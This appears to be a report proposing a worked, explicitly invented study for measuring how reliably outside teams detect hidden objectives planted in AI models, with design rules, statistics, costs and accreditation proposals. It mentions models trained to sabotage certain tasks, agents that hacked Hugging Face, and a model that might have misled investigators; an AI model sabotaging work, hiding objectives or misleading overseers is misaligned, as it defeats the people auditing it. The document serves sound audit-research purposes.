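Several organisations have examined the same models since 2025, but none of the published cases measures reproducibility. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from testing each other's public models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned, and OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily. Each company used its own tests, so a difference between their findings could come from the tests as easily as from the testers. Nobody had planted anything in the models, so there was no answer key to check the findings against.

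A second organisation may also review the first one's evidence without auditing the model. METR did this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it describes as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report from August 2026. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though METR says nothing was redacted and the conclusions stayed the same. Such a review can find faulty reasoning but not a behaviour that Anthropic's own tests failed to provoke.

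Reviewers who know the first team's conclusion may also be too ready to agree with it. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's answer. The true answers in those cases were unknown, so the study doesn't show whether the extra disagreements corrected mistakes.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot assessments by four outside organisations working inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes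 a six-week review of how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

This division of labour makes sense for finding problems, because four organisations asking the same question would leave other questions unexamined. But if Apollo Research reports a problem that Transluce does not, the difference could be due to their questions, time or access. OpenAI could learn something about reproducibility by having two of the organisations answer the same question about the same set of models, with equal access and without seeing each other's conclusions. Including a few models with planted problems and a few clean ones would also show which organisation was right when they disagreed about those models.

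## A worked study design

The hypothetical study below has enough teams and models to estimate a hit rate and a false alarm rate for a group of auditors, and to show how often two teams agree. Comparing two organisations on a few models would give OpenAI only a rough idea of how well either performs.

### Ten teams and 60 models

The testers build 30 planted models, each with a different hidden objective, and 30 clean models, each from its own training run. Two teams separately audit each model, and each team audits 12 models. That makes 120 audits, with 60 verdicts on each kind of model.

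Ten teams can form 45 pairs. The testers give each pair one model that both teams audit, and give 15 of the pairs a second, which uses all 60 models. Any two teams then share at least one model, so the testers can compare teams even though they audit different sets.

A random draw decides which 30 of the 60 models are planted. Each team gets six planted models on average, usually between four and eight, and knows only that half of the 60 are planted. If a team is certain it has found six, each of its other six models still has a 44% chance of being planted (24 of the remaining 54). If teams knew that each had exactly six, a team that had found six could clear the rest without examining them.

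A planted behaviour can spread beyond its intended setting. After training each model, the testers should therefore measure how often each behaviour appears inside and outside its setting, and record this in the answer key. Treutlein and colleagues made training examples for their saboteurs by telling a model to rate from 1 to 10 how likely each task was to be Anthropic's own work, and to sabotage the task only if the rating was at least 5. The trained saboteurs still damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch.

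The clean models get the same kind and amount of extra training on harmless material, and ten of them also get an odd but harmless habit. Treutlein and colleagues checked that their five models did about equally well on general ability tests, including a set of difficult science questions. The testers need to do the same, or auditors might recognise planted models by their lower scores. The testers also compare the clean models with a released one and retrain any that behave much worse, since both clean models in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment did.

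### What the testers fix in advance

Cuellar and colleagues cite US and European guidance that researchers should write the analysis plan for a clinical trial before it starts, including how they will handle missing data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, also recommends registering the questions and success criteria of real audits in advance. The plan for the invented study contains these rules.

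| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Access | Chat, private reasoning, weights and activations, but no training data and no comparison with other models |
| Budget | 40 person-hours and $1,000 of computing per audit |
| Answer | A probability that the model is planted, and one description of its objective |
| Threshold | A probability of 68% or more counts as a flag |
| Partly correct descriptions | Counted separately from complete ones |
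| Unfinished audits | Counted as errors in the main result and as correct in a second calculation |
| Answer key | Held by an outside custodian; staff who answer the teams' questions never see it |
| Publication | The plan before the study, and all 120 probabilities afterwards under team codes |

The threshold suits a developer who would act on a 10% chance of a hidden objective and thinks 5% of its models have one. Raising that probability from 5% to 10% takes evidence about 2.1 times as likely if the model has a hidden objective as if it does not. In the test, where half the models have a planted objective, the same evidence gives a probability of 2.1 ÷ 3.1, or 68%. If the testers used a 10% threshold, they would count a model as flagged even when the evidence strongly suggested it was clean.

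The budget covers computing as well as hours because computing can cost far more than people, so two teams with equal hours could have very unequal resources. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the work used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. At an assumed $200 an hour, the investigators' time would have cost about $29,000.

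The investigators took longer than the two days they had planned, so teams in the study could overrun too. The investigators also used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages, and could not rule out that it had misled them, because a version of it took part in the attack. Each team must therefore disclose which AI models it uses as tools.

A complete description of an objective must include what the model does and when. Suppose a planted model recommends an invented company's products, but only to users who mention a deadline. The description "It promotes this company" would be partly correct. The testers do not give such answers half a point, because two vague descriptions would then count as much as one complete description. Two people who do not know which team wrote a description compare it with the key, and a third settles any disagreement.

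Publishing every objective would spoil the models for later tests, so the testers describe 15 of the 30 objectives and keep the others for the next round. They also put distinctive marker text in the published descriptions so that people can later check whether a new model was trained on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests this precaution for test material.

### The invented results

All the teams finish their audits, which is easier to arrange in an invented study than in a real one.

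| | Both teams flag | One team flags | Neither team flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30 planted models** | 19 | 7 | 4 | 45 of 60 |
| **30 clean models** | 1 | 4 | 25 | 6 of 60 |

The hit rate is 75% and the false alarm rate is 10%. When planning the study, the testers assumed a correlation of 0.4 between two verdicts on the same model and 0.1 between two verdicts by the same team. Each model has two verdicts, and each team gives an average of six on each kind of model. The design effect, the factor by which these correlations increase the variance of the estimated rate, is therefore 1 + (1 × 0.4) + (5 × 0.1) = 1.9. The 60 verdicts give about as much information as 32 independent ones (60 ÷ 1.9). The uneven split of planted models between teams would typically lower this to about 31.

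| | Result | 95% interval if all 60 verdicts were independent | 95% interval with 32 effective verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | 75% | 62% to 85% | 57% to 89% |
| **False alarm rate** | 10% | 4% to 21% | 2% to 26% |

The last column contains the intervals to publish. They do not account for the fact that the testers chose the 30 objectives, so the hit rate for real objectives could be below 57%.

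The testers can also check their assumed correlations against the results. The two teams agreed on 23 of the 30 planted models, which implies a correlation of about 0.38. For the clean models it is about 0.26, but a small change in the results would move that figure a lot. If both teams had flagged the same two clean models and only one team had flagged each of two others, there would still have been six false alarms, but the correlation would have been 0.63. Because the estimate is so unstable, the testers were right to choose a value beforehand.

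One team raised three of the six false alarms, but this could be chance. If false alarms fell at random on ten teams with equal numbers of clean models, some team would get at least three about 16% of the time. Six clean models are also too few to show that a team with no false alarms has a low false alarm rate.

The teams did less well at naming the objective. Of their 45 hits, 27 included a complete description, ten a partly correct one and eight a wrong one. Audits of planted models therefore produced a complete description 45% of the time (27 ÷ 60), or 62% if partly correct ones count. The 45% figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix.

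### What the results mean for a developer

If 5% of real models have a hidden objective, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged model is affected:

(0.75 × 0.05) ÷ [(0.75 × 0.05) + (0.10 × 0.95)] = 28%

A cleared model has a 1.4% chance of being affected. Both figures depend on the teams performing the same way in real work, where planted models don't make up half of what they see.

Most of the statistical uncertainty in the 28% comes from the false alarm rate. With the hit rate held at 75%, a false alarm rate of 2% would raise the figure to 66%, and one of 26% would lower it to 13%. Varying the hit rate across its interval moves the figure only between 23% and 32%. Testing more clean models and fewer planted ones would help modestly. With 20 planted and 40 clean models, the effective number of verdicts on clean models would rise from 32 to 38, and the effective number on planted models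 would fall to 24.

Because two teams audited every model, the testers can also work out what a developer would gain by hiring two.

| Rule for flagging a model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Chance that a flag is right, if 5% are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team flags it | 75% | 10% | 28% |
| At least one of two teams flags it | 87% | 17% | 21% |
| Both of two teams flag it | 63% | 3% | 50% |

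If the teams' errors were independent, a flag from both would be right 75% of the time. The 50% in the table is a rough estimate because it depends on a single clean model that both teams wrongly flagged. A cautious developer might investigate any model that either team flags, and hold back a release without further investigation only if both teams flag the model.

### What the study would cost

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives prices for audits, which it calls loose and very uncertain. The lightest kind of audit takes a few weeks to a few months and costs $300,000 to $600,000. A more thorough one that takes several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight several million dollars a year. At the price of the lightest kind, 120 audits would cost $36 million to $72 million.

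Besides hidden objectives, those audits cover things such as dangerous capabilities and some of the company's internal decisions. A test audit can be much smaller. The next table uses invented prices, with all staff paid $200 an hour.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training and checking 60 models | 20 hours and $2,000 of computing each | $360,000 |
| Auditors' time | 120 audits of 40 hours | $960,000 |
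| Auditors' computing | $1,000 per audit | $120,000 |
| Custodian, help desk and scoring | 800 hours | $160,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1.6 million** |

The total cost is of the same order as the price of one thorough commercial audit. Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, and they could afford a study like this if they split the cost. Keeping the price low requires short audits, though, and a team that finds 75% of hidden objectives in a working week might find more in three months.

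A more precise study would need more teams as well as more models. If the same ten teams audited 120 models, the effective number of verdicts of each kind would rise only from 32 to 48. With 20 teams, it would reach 63. Cuellar and colleagues recommend using iMRMC, a free software package from the US Food and Drug Administration, to calculate such numbers before a study begins.

### Using an agent to rank the models first

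Some teams will get harder models than others by chance. To reduce this imbalance, the testers can run an investigator agent 16 times on each model before the human teams start, then divide the models that are hard for the agent evenly among the teams. At an assumed $20 a run, the 960 runs would cost about $19,000.

The runs also take little effort and can catch mistakes in the test models. If the agent never finds a planted behaviour, the testers should check that the training worked. If it repeatedly reports the same objective in a clean model, the model may have accidentally acquired a real problem, and someone should investigate before the ten teams receive it.

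The testers should not use the ranking to drop models, because the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues showed that agents and people can find different things hard. Dropping every model that is easy for the agent would also lower the measured hit rate, most of all for teams that use a similar agent.

The agent could also take part as an eleventh team. Cuellar and colleagues suggest including automated methods as participants in firearms studies, partly because others can repeat an automated analysis exactly if the software and data are public. The testers would have to allow the agent to report that it found nothing and choose in advance which of its runs counts.

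### Cheaper designs and what they give up

With the same invented prices and correlations, the testers could save money in several ways.

| Design | Cost | Effective verdicts of each kind | What the testers can no longer measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full study | $1.6 million | 32 | |
| One team per model | $1.06 million | 25 | How often teams agree on a model |
| 20 models, each audited by six teams | $1.36 million | 17 | Performance across a wide range of objectives |
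| Planted models only | $0.88 million | 32 planted, no clean | The false alarm rate, and so what a flag is worth |
| Four hours per audit | $0.74 million | 32 | What teams can find in a week |

Using fewer models is a poor bargain. It saves only 15% of the cost and loses almost half the information.

One team per model is the best choice for someone who only wants average error rates. It saves a third of the cost and still leaves 25 effective verdicts. The testers could also spend the full $1.6 million on having single teams audit 96 models, which would give about 35 effective verdicts. Auditing each model a second time therefore reduces precision very little, and it shows the testers how often teams repeat each other's errors.

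Shortening the audits is a better way to reduce the work than leaving out the clean models, if the testers also run full 40-hour audits on a few of the models to see how much the extra time helps. Without clean models, every audit would test whether a team can find a problem, but the teams would soon notice that every model had one, and even the hit rate would be unreliable.

An even cheaper study could use only investigator agents. It would take no time from human auditors, and the testers could repeat it whenever a new agent came out. But it would not measure the error rate of any human team, including teams that use the same agents as tools.

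### Proposals to accredit auditors

Several 2026 proposals would decide who may audit AI developers mostly by the auditors' qualifications, independence and procedures. California has gone furthest in law. A press release from the California State Senate describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, which must have appropriate expertise and use credible methods. The state must start certifying them by January 2028. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

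ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* explains that the international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the skills, independence and processes of firms that certify how an organisation manages its AI. A firm could do this certification well without being able to find a hidden objective in a model. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality reviews for the auditors hired under the White House accord.

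*Frontier AI Auditing* has the most detailed plan. It proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, one of which could be for alignment. A separate body would inspect auditors and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. The paper suggests that quality could be measured by checking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and by having a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access.

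These measures would reveal careless or inconsistent work, but not errors that auditors share. In the invented study, both teams cleared four of the 30 planted models. A repeat audit of any of these would have confirmed the first, and only the answer key shows that both were wrong. The paper also calls for research into quality indicators that are hard to game, and results on unpublished planted and clean models would be a good candidate. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. A test of auditors could have the same fault if its models were unrealistic.

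The invented study is too small to accredit anyone, because each team audits only about six clean models. An accrediting body could instead give each team ten planted and ten clean models a year. At the prices above, this would cost $180,000 per team, plus the cost of the models. After three years and 30 clean models without a false alarm, a team could show that its false-alarm rate was below 10%, provided its staff and tools had not changed much. Desai warns that expensive assurance could exclude smaller developers, and a test at this price could also exclude smaller audit firms unless the body or the developers paid for it.
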